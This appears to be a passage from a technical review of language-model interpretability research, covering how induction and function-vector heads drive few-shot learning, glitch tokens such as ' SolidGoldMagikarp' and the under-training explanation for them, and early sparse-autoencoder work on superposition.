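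They also considered that these heads may keep performing induction but combine it with other functions. The induction score would then fall because each head's attention is split among them. But if few-shot learning depended on this combination, function-vector heads with little sign of induction should matter less, and ablating those heads still did substantial harm.

### Copying tokens and copying meanings

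In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) divided induction into two routes. They started from a problem with the looser rule from 2022. Translation often replaces a word of several tokens with one that has a different number of tokens, so a head that works one token at a time would become misaligned.

Suppose a model is repeating a text that contains "windowpane", which it splits into "window", "p" and "ane". Just before the word comes up again, a token induction head attends to "window", the next token to copy. The paper's new type, a concept induction head, attends to "ane" and copies the meaning of the whole word, because models tend to gather a word's meaning at its last token.

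To find concept heads, Feucht and colleagues looked for heads that raise the probability of a word's second token before the model has reached the first. A head that copies one token at a time would not be expected to do this. In all four models they studied, the strongest effects for real names and phrases were at least three times those for strings of random tokens, so the heads were not just copying several tokens in advance. Most of the heads with the highest concept scores were not among those with the highest token scores.

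Ablations further separated concept heads from token heads. The researchers gave the models a list of ten words and the start of a second list, which could be a copy of the first, a translation, or a list of synonyms or antonyms. In Llama-2-7B, ablating concept heads reduced accuracy on translation, synonyms and antonyms but left exact copying intact. Ablating token heads destroyed the model's ability to copy random tokens, but it could still do the tasks that depend on meaning. The model could copy ordinary English words after either ablation, presumably because either kind of head is enough for that. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B gave similar results, but ablating token heads in Pythia-6.9B had less clear effects.

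When the researchers ablated 32 token heads and asked for an exact copy, the models paraphrased instead. Llama-2-7B changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and rearranged the rest of the sentence. Llama-3-8B turned a four-line Python loop into a single line that does the same thing.

This refines the 2022 suggestion that heads that copy random tokens also handle abstract patterns. Some heads do both, and Feucht and colleagues found a few that seem to attend to both the next token and the end of the next word. But in these models, one set of heads did most of the literal copying and another did most of the copying by meaning. In OLMo-2-7B, some concept heads started out with high token-copying scores, much as function-vector heads in Pythia started out with high induction scores. This pattern was harder to see for concept heads in Pythia.

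### Whether a wider definition can still fail

Someone who accepts all these results could still defend the original hypothesis by calling concept heads and function-vector heads generalised induction heads. Olsson and colleagues had already proposed in 2022 that large models rely on circuits with "the same or similar mechanism" that match and complete patterns approximately.

The word "similar" could cover almost anything. Every attention head copies information from earlier positions, and any head that helps a model learn from examples must attend to those examples. If that is enough to make it an induction head, the claim that induction heads drive few-shot learning is true by definition. Even the strict definition was somewhat loose, since the 2022 translation head counted as an induction head with a copying score of only 0.20.

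The wider claim is falsifiable if it keeps both halves of the mechanism in a general form. A generalised induction head would have to attend to a position because the preceding item resembles the current one, and its output would have to resemble the item at that position.

Concept heads nearly meet both conditions. They find the corresponding place in an earlier text and retrieve the meaning of the next word, which the model can then express in another language. The looser rule from 2022 describes this well, so the defence is reasonable for these heads.

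Function-vector heads fit at most the matching part of the definition of an induction head. They attend to answers in the examples, but their averaged output makes a model apply a task to new words even when the prompt contains no examples. A head that retrieved something like an earlier answer would not have this effect. One could widen the definition again to include heads that retrieve the relation between question and answer, but this would give up copying, the simple mechanism that made induction heads attractive as an explanation.

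Under the strict definition, the claim that induction heads are the main mechanism of few-shot learning in large models is disputed. Ablations in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B support a large role, while ablations that spare function-vector heads suggest a small one. Both findings could be partly right if induction matters for copying labels and function vectors matter for tasks such as antonyms.

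These ablations don't show whether a model could learn from examples if induction heads had never formed. Yin and Steinhardt suggest removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop. If function-vector heads didn't develop, a model would need induction heads to acquire few-shot learning, even if it hardly used them for few-shot learning once trained.

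## Glitch tokens and the under-training explanation

Repeating a word from the prompt is one of the easiest tasks for a language model, which can use induction heads to do it. But in January 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins found more than a hundred vocabulary entries that GPT-3 models could not reliably repeat. The explanation that has held up best starts with how developers build a model's vocabulary.

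### How a string gets its own token

Most developers build a model's vocabulary with a procedure called byte-pair encoding, which they run before training the model. It starts with a sample of text split into single bytes (an English letter is one byte). It finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring units, joins the pair into a new vocabulary entry, and rewrites the sample using that entry. It repeats these steps until the vocabulary reaches its planned size, which was 50,257 entries for GPT-2 and GPT-3.

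Suppose the sample contains the username "zibo" thousands of times, and the letters "zi" hardly ever occur anywhere else. The procedure first joins "z" and "i", then "zi" and "b", then "zib" and "o", which gives the username its own token. The fragments "zi" and "zib" also stay in the vocabulary, but the tokenizer almost never uses them because it keeps merging until it reaches "zibo".

In the GPT-2 vocabulary, for example, entries 40240, 40241 and 40242 are "oreAndOnline", "InstoreAndOnline" and "BuyableInstoreAndOnline". The numbers follow the order the procedure created the entries in, so these three came from successive merges, and the first two strings probably occurred almost only inside the third.

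This procedure does not depend on the model's training text, which developers often choose and filter separately. If they leave out the pages where "zibo" appeared, the token stays in the vocabulary, but the model is not trained on it.

### Strange strings at the centre of the clusters

Rumbelow and Watkins were working on a method for finding prompts that lead a model to a chosen output. As part of this they sorted token embeddings into clusters, and to see what each cluster was about, they looked up the token nearest its centre. They expected a word typical of the cluster. Instead they kept getting the same few odd strings, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". (The space after the first quotation mark is part of the token.)

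Web searches turned up little, so they asked ChatGPT about the strings. It reliably treated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as the word "distribute". It repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182", and with most of the other strings it stopped after the opening quotation mark.

Rumbelow and Watkins then tested an older GPT-3 model, davinci-instruct-beta, which they could query automatically. They worded the request to repeat a string in a dozen ways and set the temperature to 0, which should make the model choose its most probable token every time. The replies included insults, wrong spellings, unrelated words and evasions such as "I can't hear you." When asked to repeat " guiActiveUn", the model answered "You are a banana" about half the time and "You are not a robot" the other half. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that this unexpected variation occurred because several continuations were almost equally probable,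 so that tiny rounding errors determined which one the model produced.

To find more such tokens, they tested all 50,257 with a prompt of this kind and discarded the ones the model repeated correctly. They gave the remaining few thousand to ChatGPT in lists of 50, which left 374. They called 133 of these "truly weird" and 241 "merely confused". The confused ones were mostly word fragments. For example, ChatGPT repeated "ysics" as "physics" and "bsite" as "website".

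The post and the discussion under it offered three ideas about what these tokens had in common: their position in embedding space, their origin in usernames and machine-generated text, and a lack of training. The ideas are compatible, but later evidence supported them to very different degrees.

### The centre of embedding space

Many of the strange tokens were among those nearest the centroid, the average of all the embeddings. In GPT-J, an open model that uses the GPT-2 vocabulary, " SolidGoldMagikarp" lay 0.063 from the centroid, while the average distance was about 1. Rumbelow and Watkins had first suspected, wrongly, that the strange tokens had the shortest embedding vectors.

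The pair then measured the same distances in two sizes of GPT-2. In GPT-2 small, the strange tokens again tended to be close to the centroid, but in GPT-2 XL they tended to be as far from it as possible. The token " petertodd", which produced some of the most disturbing replies, was the 74th nearest to the centroid in GPT-J but at an ordinary distance in both versions of GPT-2. Nobody outside OpenAI could check GPT-3, where the behaviour was most striking, because the company never published that model's embeddings.

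In the GPT-J list, the 28 tokens nearest the centroid all lie between 0.0618 and 0.0643 from it, and the next one is at 0.068. GPT-J's embeddings have 4,096 dimensions, and in a space that large, vectors drawn at random from the same distribution are all almost equally far from their average. One would therefore expect this narrow band if these tokens still had their random starting values, perhaps shrunk a little by weight decay, while training had moved the others outwards. In another model, with different starting values, untrained tokens could end up somewhere else.

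GPT-2 uses the same table to read tokens and to score them as outputs, so the vector for a token that never occurs in training still changes as the model learns not to predict it. GPT-J has separate tables, so this effect cannot explain the pattern there.

Vauban's *Tokenizer Embedding Analysis*, part of the documentation for a software toolkit, reports that 85 of 133 known GPT glitch tokens lie in the interior of the embedding cloud, and cautions that distances correlate with the problem but do not cause it. The claim that glitch tokens lie near the centre is overturned as a general rule. The pattern was useful to Rumbelow and Watkins, but it was an accident of the model they examined.

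### Usernames, shop pages and game logs

The idea about origins held up much better. Rumbelow and Watkins had noticed that many of the strings looked like text from online shops, Reddit threads and game logs. A commenter then found " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan", " RandomRedditorWithNo", " Smartstocks" and " Adinida" together in a public file for the leaderboard of r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upwards, one number per post.

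The most active members had posted tens or hundreds of thousands of times, so their names would appear very often in a raw copy of Reddit. But posts that contain only a number are an obvious thing to filter out of training data. Willison (2023), a software developer who blogs about language models, noted in June of that year that GPT-4 read " davidjl" as "jndl" or "JDL". The token may come from the member davidjl123, who had 163,477 posts.

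Another group, including " Leilan", " Skydragon" and " Mechdragon", comes from the Japanese mobile game Puzzle & Dragons. *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon* (Watkins, 2023) reports that a forum user found garbled text dumps from the game in the publicly available fifth of the data OpenAI used to make the vocabulary.

The origin of such tokens is certain for StarCoder2, a later family of code models, because its developers published the data they used to build its tokenizer. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) traced several of its strange tokens to single documents. One was a Java file that tested the maximum length of variable names by repeating a long string of mock Latin. Another was a file of solutions to a word game, sorted by dialect, which had put Swiss German words into the vocabulary. One very repetitive file can therefore be enough to give a string its own token, even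 if the string isn't common across the sample.

The claim that such strings came from usernames and scraped machine text has held up. But the source of a string does not explain why a model fails on it, because a username that also occurred often in the training data would be an ordinary token.

### Why a token that never occurs leaves a trace

Rumbelow and Watkins offered the lack of training on these tokens as a "possible, partial explanation", but could not test it on GPT-3. A model learns how to use a token's embedding only from texts that contain the token. Without such texts, the later layers receive a nearly random vector. The model also never learns to produce the token, because it is never the correct prediction during training. Repeating a token requires both abilities, so a model that never trained on the token should fail to repeat it.

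Land and Bartolo, who worked at the AI company Cohere, turned this into a method that can be applied to any model with public weights. The method relies on a difference in how training updates a model's input and output tables. Training changes the input table only for tokens that occur in the text, but it changes the output table for every token at every step, because the model assigns each vocabulary entry a probability and training corrects all of them.

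Let h be the final residual stream vector at some position and u(i) the row of the output table for token i, so that the token's logit is u(i) · h. One step of training by plain gradient descent changes the row by

η (y(i) − p(i)) h

Here η is the step size, p(i) is the probability the model gave to token i, and y(i) is 1 if token i was the right answer and 0 otherwise. For a token that is never the right answer, the update is always −η p(i) h, which pushes its row away from h. Over millions of steps, the rows of all such tokens move away from the average of the model's output vectors, so they end up pointing in a similar direction.

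Land and Bartolo used this in four steps:

1. They set aside tokens that ordinary text can never produce, and tokens that contain only part of a character.
2. They ranked the rest by how under-trained they looked. If a model has a separate input table, they used the length of each token's input vector, since weight decay shrinks the vectors of unused tokens towards zero. If the model has one shared table, they took some entries known to be unused, such as placeholders, averaged their rows to get a reference vector r, and calculated each token's cosine distance from it: 1 − (u(i) · r) / (|u(i)| |r|). A distance near 0 means that the token's row points the same way as the unused ones.
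3. They took the most suspicious 2 percent.
4. They gave the model repetitive prompts that make it almost certain to output an ordinary token, and counted a candidate as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1 percent in all of them.

The most direct test of the explanation used OLMo, a model whose training data is public. The measures from step 2 correlated strongly with the number of times each token had occurred in training, over ten orders of magnitude. Land and Bartolo also ran the prompts on all 49,575 eligible OLMo tokens, and 191 failed. The 993 most suspicious tokens included 175 of these, while a random selection of 993 would have included about four.

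The results for different models add a kind of natural experiment, because some models share a vocabulary but learned from different text.

| Model | Vocabulary | Candidates tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 | 999 | 67 |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2 | 999 | 103 |
| GPT-J | GPT-2 | 999 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | GPT-NeoX | 993 | 10 |
| Pythia 6.7B | GPT-NeoX | 993 | 14 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | 993 | 178 |

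The developers of GPT-NeoX built its vocabulary from the dataset they trained it on, and the model has very few bad tokens. OLMo reuses that vocabulary and has many more. GPT-J and Phi-2 reuse GPT-2's vocabulary, and both have more bad tokens than GPT-2 XL. The under-training explanation predicts this pattern, while an explanation based on the strings alone would predict similar numbers for models with the same vocabulary.

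Land and Bartolo typically confirmed between 0.1 and 1 percent of a model's vocabulary as glitch tokens. Some models did worse, including Qwen1.5 32B, which failed on 2,450 of 2,966 candidates. Its developers had extended a large vocabulary borrowed from OpenAI. Land and Bartolo could test closed models only by asking them to repeat tokens. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o failed on many of the tokens that had failed in open models with the same vocabulary. GPT-4o has a new vocabulary with glitch tokens of its own, some of them apparently from Chinese advertisements. Claude 2.1 failed on some candidates, but Land and Bartolo found none that made the Claude 3 models fail.

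The under-training explanation has held for the most severe cases, but training frequency is not the only influence. Gemma 2B failed on 3,161 candidates and Gemma 7B on 800 from the same vocabulary, which suggests that a larger model can often repeat a token that a smaller model in the same family fails to repeat.

### Whether glitch tokens and under-trained tokens are the same

"Glitch" describes a model's behavior when given a token, while "under-trained" describes how the token was trained. Most tokens in Rumbelow and Watkins's list are probably both, but a token can be one without being the other.

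A badly under-trained token can be harmless. In Cohere's Command R models, Land and Bartolo found more than 1,400 emoji entries that had clearly received no training. A configuration problem kept the tokenizer from ever producing them, so no user could trigger them by typing an emoji. A model can also handle a token adequately without much training on it. AI21's Jamba model had only six confirmed tokens among 1,280 candidates, although the strict 1 percent threshold may hide milder failures.

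The reverse also happens with Jamba's start-of-text token. Its vectors show that the model saw it in training, yet in the repetition test the model never gave it a probability above about one in a hundred million. Because the token comes before all other text, the model has read it many times but has presumably had little or no practice predicting it. One could call the token under-trained as an output, but not because the model rarely saw it.

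Whether a token is a glitch token depends on the model. Land and Bartolo confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp" as one in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2, for which OpenAI originally made the vocabulary. They thought this was because the two later models' training data was further removed from the text used to build the vocabulary.

Other researchers have searched for the behaviour without first asking about its cause. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) reviews three of their methods. GlitchHunter connects tokens with similar embeddings into a graph, tests the members of suspicious clusters, then repeats the process. It comes from a 2024 study that also classified glitch tokens and their symptoms. GlitchProber looks for unusual attention patterns and unusual values in the middle layers. GlitchMiner uses gradients to search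 for tokens that make the model's next-token prediction most uncertain.

GlitchHunter relies on glitch tokens lying close together, which is likely if they all lack training but less likely if they fail for different reasons. GlitchMiner could miss a token that a model confidently mistakes for another word, as ChatGPT did when it mistook " SolidGoldMagikarp" for "distribute". GlitchProber makes neither assumption, but it requires running the model and reading its internal values. None of the three measures how often a token occurred in training, so their success in finding glitch tokens doesn't test the under-training explanation.

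The two terms have grown further apart in meaning as researchers have added tests. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) call a token a glitch token if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. By this standard, 17 percent of the tokens in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (22,026 of 128,256) are glitch tokens. Land and Bartolo had confirmed 556 in Llama 3 8B, whose vocabulary is the same size.

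A model can use a word correctly without being able to count its letters, so much of this difference comes from the definition. Tokens on which the model failed only the counting test made up between 15 and 29 percent of each model's total. Without them, the Llama model's total would still be more than 15,000, and many of those may be spelling failures. The 70-billion-parameter version failed on about 6,000 fewer tokens. Both versions presumably learned from much the same text, so a lack of training data can't explain all of the smaller one's failures.

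### Recent models and a repair from outside

OpenAI changed ChatGPT on 14 February 2023, within days of the first post, and ChatGPT stopped failing on the tokens in that list. Watkins thought the new version probably split strings such as " petertodd" into several ordinary tokens. The problem has continued with each new vocabulary. In October 2026, Tang and colleagues cited user reports of similar failures in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, though such reports don't establish the cause. The evidence from open models is firmer. In the ten that Tang and colleagues tested, 12 to 20 percent of the vocabulary failed at least one of their three tests.

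Their repair replaces only the troublesome token and leaves the model and tokenizer unchanged. For example, one model connected "fortawesome", a single token, with a game about building forts. When the researchers wrote "fort awesome" instead, the model correctly described a library of icons, so it had the information but could not retrieve it from the single token.

People had noticed the same thing in 2023. ChatGPT failed to repeat "rawdownload" in quotation marks but repeated it correctly without them, because the tokenizer then split the word and the space before it into " raw" and "download".

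Tang and colleagues first tried deleting the merge rule that creates each glitch token, so that the tokenizer would always leave it in pieces. This fixed 37 percent of the glitch tokens in Llama-3.1-8B and 41 percent in Qwen3.8-27B, but it also broke many normal tokens. "Infrastructure", for instance, is built from the glitch token "rastructure". Without the merge rule for "rastructure", the tokenizer split the whole word into three pieces, and Qwen failed the tests on it.

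GlitchPatch therefore chooses a replacement for each token separately. It lists ways to spell out the same bytes using tokens that passed all three tests, narrows them down with a quick estimate, and tries the best candidates in full prompts. Each candidate gets a score:

fixed / m − 2 × broken / m₊ − 0.02 × added / 8

Here m is the number of test prompts (12) and m₊ is the number the model already passed with the original token. "Fixed" and "broken" count the prompts whose results changed for better or worse, and "added" is the number of extra tokens. The weight of 2 discourages replacements that break prompts the model already passed. A winning replacement must also pass a separate set of prompts before it goes into a lookup table. The system then replaces each token listed in the table whenever it occurs.

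On average, GlitchPatch fixed 85.1 percent of the glitch tokens and reduced their share of the vocabulary from 14.9 to 2.3 percent. GlitchProber, which can also correct internal values while the model runs, fixed 24.6 percent. GlitchPatch cannot affect normal tokens, because it replaces only the tokens in its table. It cannot fix tokens that have no alternative spelling, which make up 5 percent of Qwen3.8-27B's glitch tokens.

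These results support part of the under-training account. If replacing one vocabulary entry restores the right answer, the fault lies in how the model handles that entry, not in what it has learned about the subject. But the results don't show that the entry was rare in training, because splitting a token into pieces might make it easier to spell or count whether or not it was rare. This can't fully explain the improvement, since splitting every glitch token into characters or bytes fixed only 48 to 54 percent of them in the three models where the researchers tried it.

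### What people read into " petertodd"

The under-training explanation predicts that a model will fail on a token, but not what it will produce instead. Watkins spent much of 2023 studying what models produce, mostly with the token " petertodd". The project began when GPT-3 responded to a slightly less polite request to repeat the token by spelling out, letter by letter, that nothing is fair in this world of madness. Watkins came to think that no amount of machine-learning theory would fully account for this kind of behaviour.

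Watkins claimed that the " petertodd" token had a consistent character within each model, but that this character varied between models. In davinci-instruct-beta, it prompted words such as "tyrant", "antagonist" and "nihilist", and poems about it were mostly bleak. In text-davinci-003, a later GPT-3 model, the poems were cheerful and usually about something else. Of 2,000 poems requested about " petertodd", 1,042 mentioned " Leilan", often as a moon goddess, and only 12 mentioned " petertodd".

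Watkins typically published 250 completions for each prompt, including the dull ones. He also ran the same prompts with randomly chosen tokens for comparison where it made sense. He described the post as an initial report and left most of the analysis for later.

Ordinary explanations could account for parts of it. " Leilan" and " Skydragon" both come from Puzzle & Dragons, so a model might well associate them with each other and with mythology. Peter Todd is a Bitcoin developer, and some of the completions concerned cryptocurrency. One commenter suggested that the token's vector might resemble a direction such as "antagonist minus protagonist", which has a meaning but no word of its own. They proposed feeding made-up vectors of this kind into an open model to see whether they produced similar stories. Another commenter thought the outputs were close to random and compared interpreting them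 to reading tarot cards.

One reader's test gives reason for caution about the themes. When the reader told GPT-3 that a list of glitch tokens was a being's coded language, it produced grandiose statements about power. When the reader sent the same kind of prompt without any tokens, GPT-3 still said that it was a sentient being striving to reach its highest potential, so the wording of the prompt was enough to produce that theme.

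The other comes from *Mapping the semantic void*, a post that prompted GPT-J to define vectors that don't correspond to any token. The definitions kept returning to a few themes, such as holes and small, flat, yellowish-white things, and the theme varied with the vector's distance from the centroid. A model can therefore produce recurring themes for a vector that represented nothing in its training data. This makes a recurring theme weaker evidence of a hidden meaning, though it doesn't explain why " petertodd" produced villains in particular.

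No one has properly repeated the GPT-3 experiments, and outsiders no longer can because OpenAI withdrew its GPT-3 models on 4 January 2024 (*′ petertodd’’s last stand*, 2024). *Exploring the petertodd / Leilan duality in GPT-2 and GPT-J* reports a quick attempt with public models that share GPT-3's vocabulary, but some of its prompts asked what "the archetype" of a token represents, which invites a mythological answer. Vauban's documentation reports only word salad from similar prompts in two small Qwen models, but notes that their size and later training make them a poor comparison with GPT-3. Watkins's figures are good evidence that particular GPT-3 models favoured certain themes in response to certain prompts, but the claim that the token had a stable character beyond those prompts remains untested.

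## Early sparse autoencoders and the features they reported

A researcher who wants to study the token " petertodd" can look up its vector in the embedding table, but no such table lists the properties that a model computes in later layers. A probe can find one of these properties only if the researcher already suspects that it is there. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find them without the researcher specifying them in advance.

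Many single neurons respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. One neuron in the image model Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

### More features than dimensions

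A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. A space with n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A network could therefore represent each feature with its own direction, with some overlap between features.

Three directions in a plane are enough to show how this works. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and represents whether a text is French, legal or computer code, using directions 120 degrees apart:

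- French: (1, 0)
- Legal: (−0.5, 0.87)
- Code: (−0.5, −0.87)

The first number in the layer's vector changes with all three features and the second with two of them, so neither number represents a single feature. If a text is French with strength 2, the vector is (2, 0). The dot product of this vector with each feature's direction is 2 for French and −1 for the other two. The −1s are interference from the overlap between directions, and a ReLU turns them into zeros, leaving French at 2 and the other features at 0.

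If the text is both French and legal, each with strength 2, the vector is (1, 1.73). The dot products are now 1, 1 and −2, so both features appear at half their true strength. If all three features are equally strong, the vectors cancel and the layer stores nothing. Superposition therefore works well only if features are sparse, meaning few are active at once.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks learn to store features this way. They trained a network to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The researchers wrote that it was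 "very unclear" what this implied for real networks.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If the superposition hypothesis is right, each activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a long list, and researchers have to recover the list from many such vectors. The version of the sparse autoencoder that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* has three equations:

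- Encoder: c = ReLU(Mx + b)
- Decoder: x̂ = Mᵀc
- Loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

Here x is an activation vector from the language model, and each row of the matrix M is the direction of one latent. The encoder takes the dot product of x with every direction and adds a bias, b. In practice the bias is negative, so small dot products fall below zero and the ReLU sets them to zero. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's activation and adds up the results.

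The first part of the loss is the squared distance between the original vector and the reconstruction. The second part is a penalty, the sum of the latents' activations weighted by α. Every direction has length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by making its directions longer and its activations smaller.

Suppose an autoencoder has learned the three directions above, with a bias of −0.1 for each latent and α = 0.2. It processes the vector (2, 0) like this:

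| Step | French | Legal | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product with (2, 0) | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Add the bias | 1.9 | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| Apply the ReLU | 1.9 | 0 | 0 |

The reconstruction is (1.9, 0). Its squared error is 0.01 and the penalty is 0.2 × 1.9 = 0.38, so the loss is 0.39.

Without the penalty, other answers would have the same loss as this one. The three directions add up to zero, so activations of 3, 1 and 1 rebuild (2, 0) perfectly, as do activations of 2, 0 and 0. The penalty is 1 for the first set and 0.4 for the second, so the sparse set has the lower loss. The penalty also causes a small error, because an activation of 1.9 gives a lower loss than the correct value of 2.

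Bricken and colleagues used separate matrices for the encoder and decoder, so the direction used to detect a latent can differ from the direction the latent adds to the reconstruction. They found this helps distinguish latents with similar directions. Cunningham and colleagues had used one matrix for both because they expected the two directions to be nearly the same.

### Planted features in synthetic data

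An autoencoder could reach a low loss while learning the wrong directions. *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, 2022), an interim report from the AI safety company Conjecture, tested for this with synthetic data built from known directions. Each data point combined about five of 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space. Some directions occurred more often than others, and some tended to occur together.

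After training the autoencoder, the researchers matched each planted direction with the most similar latent and averaged the cosine similarities. The autoencoder recovered the planted directions almost completely, as long as the penalty was neither too weak nor too strong. It still did so with eight times as many latents as planted features, which was useful because nobody knows how many features a real network has. In June 2023 *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* reproduced the result and mentioned further replications by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and by Adam Shai.

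The method did much less well on a real network, a six-layer language model with 31 million parameters. The true directions were unknown, so the Conjecture team compared autoencoders of different sizes, since any two that had found those directions should agree. The average similarity never rose above about 0.4. The team suggested that they might have trained the autoencoders too little or made them too small, or that real networks might not have consistent "true" directions.

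The synthetic data was also easy, with only twice as many features as dimensions. After commenters pointed this out, Sharkey agreed that stronger interference in real networks probably explained much of the mismatch. The report also very tentatively estimated that the small model had more than 100,000 features. Sharkey later regretted publishing a number because many readers took it too seriously.

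Results on language models soon looked better. In July 2023, the forum post *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders* described latents from one MLP layer of Pythia-70M.

### Scoring latents in the Pythia models

Cunningham and colleagues mainly studied the residual streams of Pythia-70M (512 dimensions) and Pythia-410M (1,024 dimensions). Their autoencoders had between half and eight times as many latents as dimensions, and a typical one took less than an hour to train on a single GPU.

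Nobody could inspect thousands of latents by hand, so the researchers used an automated score that a team at OpenAI had introduced earlier that year for neurons. It works as follows:

1. Record the latent's activation on every token in 50,000 short fragments of web text, rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. Show GPT-4 five of the fragments that activate the latent most strongly, and ask it to describe what the latent responds to.
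3. Give GPT-3.5 the description and ten new fragments, five with strong activations and five chosen at random, and ask it to predict the activation on each token.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. This is the latent's score.

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the activations, and a score of 0 means that the description was no help. These are the first five latents from layer 1, in the autoencoder's arbitrary order:

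| GPT-4's description, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of people's names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter W and words that begin with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5 and, more weakly, some names and nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

These scores are modest, so the case for the latents depends on how they compare with alternatives. The researchers compared 150 latents per layer with the residual stream's own axes, random directions, principal components, and directions found by independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose values are far from a bell curve. In the early layers, the latents scored much higher than all of these. By layer 4 they were about level with independent component analysis, and in the last layer they had almost no advantage. The residual stream's own axes were no easier to interpret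 than random directions.

Half of the test fragments contain strong activations, so a description can score well by only separating strong activations from weak ones. When the researchers used only random fragments, all the scores fell, but the latents still scored higher than the alternatives.

Autoencoders with fewer latents than the residual stream has dimensions got similarly high scores. Such autoencoders cannot recover more features than there are dimensions, so high scores alone do not show that the method has undone superposition.

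### Editing a prediction with a few latents

For a causal test, Cunningham and colleagues used activation patching on sentences in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to someone. The model should predict "Bob". The researchers saved the latents' activations from a version with Vanessa in Bob's place, then used them to edit the residual stream of the original run at layer 11 of Pythia-410M:

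x′ = x + Σ (c̄ⱼ − cⱼ) fⱼ

Here fⱼ is the direction of latent j, cⱼ is its activation in the original run, and c̄ⱼ is its activation in the Vanessa run. The sum covers only the latents the researchers chose to edit. They added latents to this set one by one, roughly in order of effect, and measured how close the model's predictions came to those of the Vanessa run.

Editing latents required fewer and smaller changes than editing principal components to bring the predictions equally close to the target. An autoencoder trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, so the penalty seems to be responsible for it. The comparison covers only one task, and Cunningham and colleagues said they needed more work to know whether the result would generalise.

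They also examined a few latents individually. One was active almost only on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowered the logit for "s", the token that often comes next in words such as "let's". Two others responded to the apostrophes in words such as "I'll" and "don't".

The formula starts from the original vector x, so the edited vector still contains everything the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. That was a considerable amount, since replacing the layer 2 vectors of Pythia-70M with their reconstructions raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. A perplexity of 25 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens. The method also worked less well on MLP layers, where many latents never became active.

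### A one-layer model at Anthropic

Bricken and colleagues studied a much smaller network, a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons, but trained their autoencoders on far more data. They used 8 billion activation vectors, compared with at most 50 million in the Pythia work. Their autoencoders had between 512 and 131,072 latents, and they concentrated on one with 4,096.

Because the team did not fully trust any automatic measure, one researcher scored a random sample of latents and neurons without knowing which were which. Scores went up to 14 and reflected how specific an explanation was and how well it fitted both the activations and the effects on the output. The examples came from the full range of activation strengths, because many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning when judged only by their strongest examples. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons,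 for which the scorer typically could not form a hypothesis.

Claude then wrote descriptions of latents and neurons and used them to predict activations, again more accurately for latents. In a separate test, Claude used the descriptions to judge which tokens a latent or neuron would make more likely. It was right 74 percent of the time for latents and 58 percent for neurons; chance was 50 percent. This test is informative because the autoencoder is trained only on activations, not on their effects on the output.

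The most detailed example is a latent for Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13 percent of the training tokens, but 81 percent of the tokens that activated this latent and 98 percent of those that activated it strongly. The neuron that matched it best responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Removing the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. When the researchers fixed the latent at its highest observed value while the model continued a list of numbers, the model produced Arabic script. They chose this latent as one of a few to study closely, partly because a computer can easily check whether a character is Arabic.

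They also reported that replacing the MLP activations with their reconstructions preserved 79 percent of the loss reduction from the MLP layer. They thought such percentages were overestimates, because a transformer trained from scratch with a small MLP layer could reach similar figures.

The automated score can reflect patterns in the text alone. As a control, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of the transformer's weight matrices, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained an autoencoder on the shuffled network. The median automated score was higher for this network than for the real one. Many of the shuffled network's latents responded to a single token, such as "file", which made them trivial to describe. The real network's latents scored higher in the human scoring, and also in the automated scoring once single-token latents were excluded. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret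 Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) later examined this problem in larger models.

### What the two papers claimed

By October 2023 the two teams had made three claims, with different degrees of confidence:

- **Latents are easier to interpret than neurons.** Both papers stated this firmly. For the residual stream, where there are no neurons, Cunningham and colleagues made the comparison with other sets of directions.
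- **Latents give finer causal control.** Cunningham and colleagues claimed that latents locate the cause of a behaviour more precisely than earlier decompositions. Bricken and colleagues claimed that changing a latent steers the model's output in a predictable way.
- **Latents are the network's own features.** Cunningham and colleagues came close to this when they wrote that it is "possible to resolve superposition in language models". Bricken and colleagues called their own position "agnostic", though they thought that features had some existence beyond individual models.

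Both papers also called the latents "features", a word that makes it easy to take the third claim for granted.

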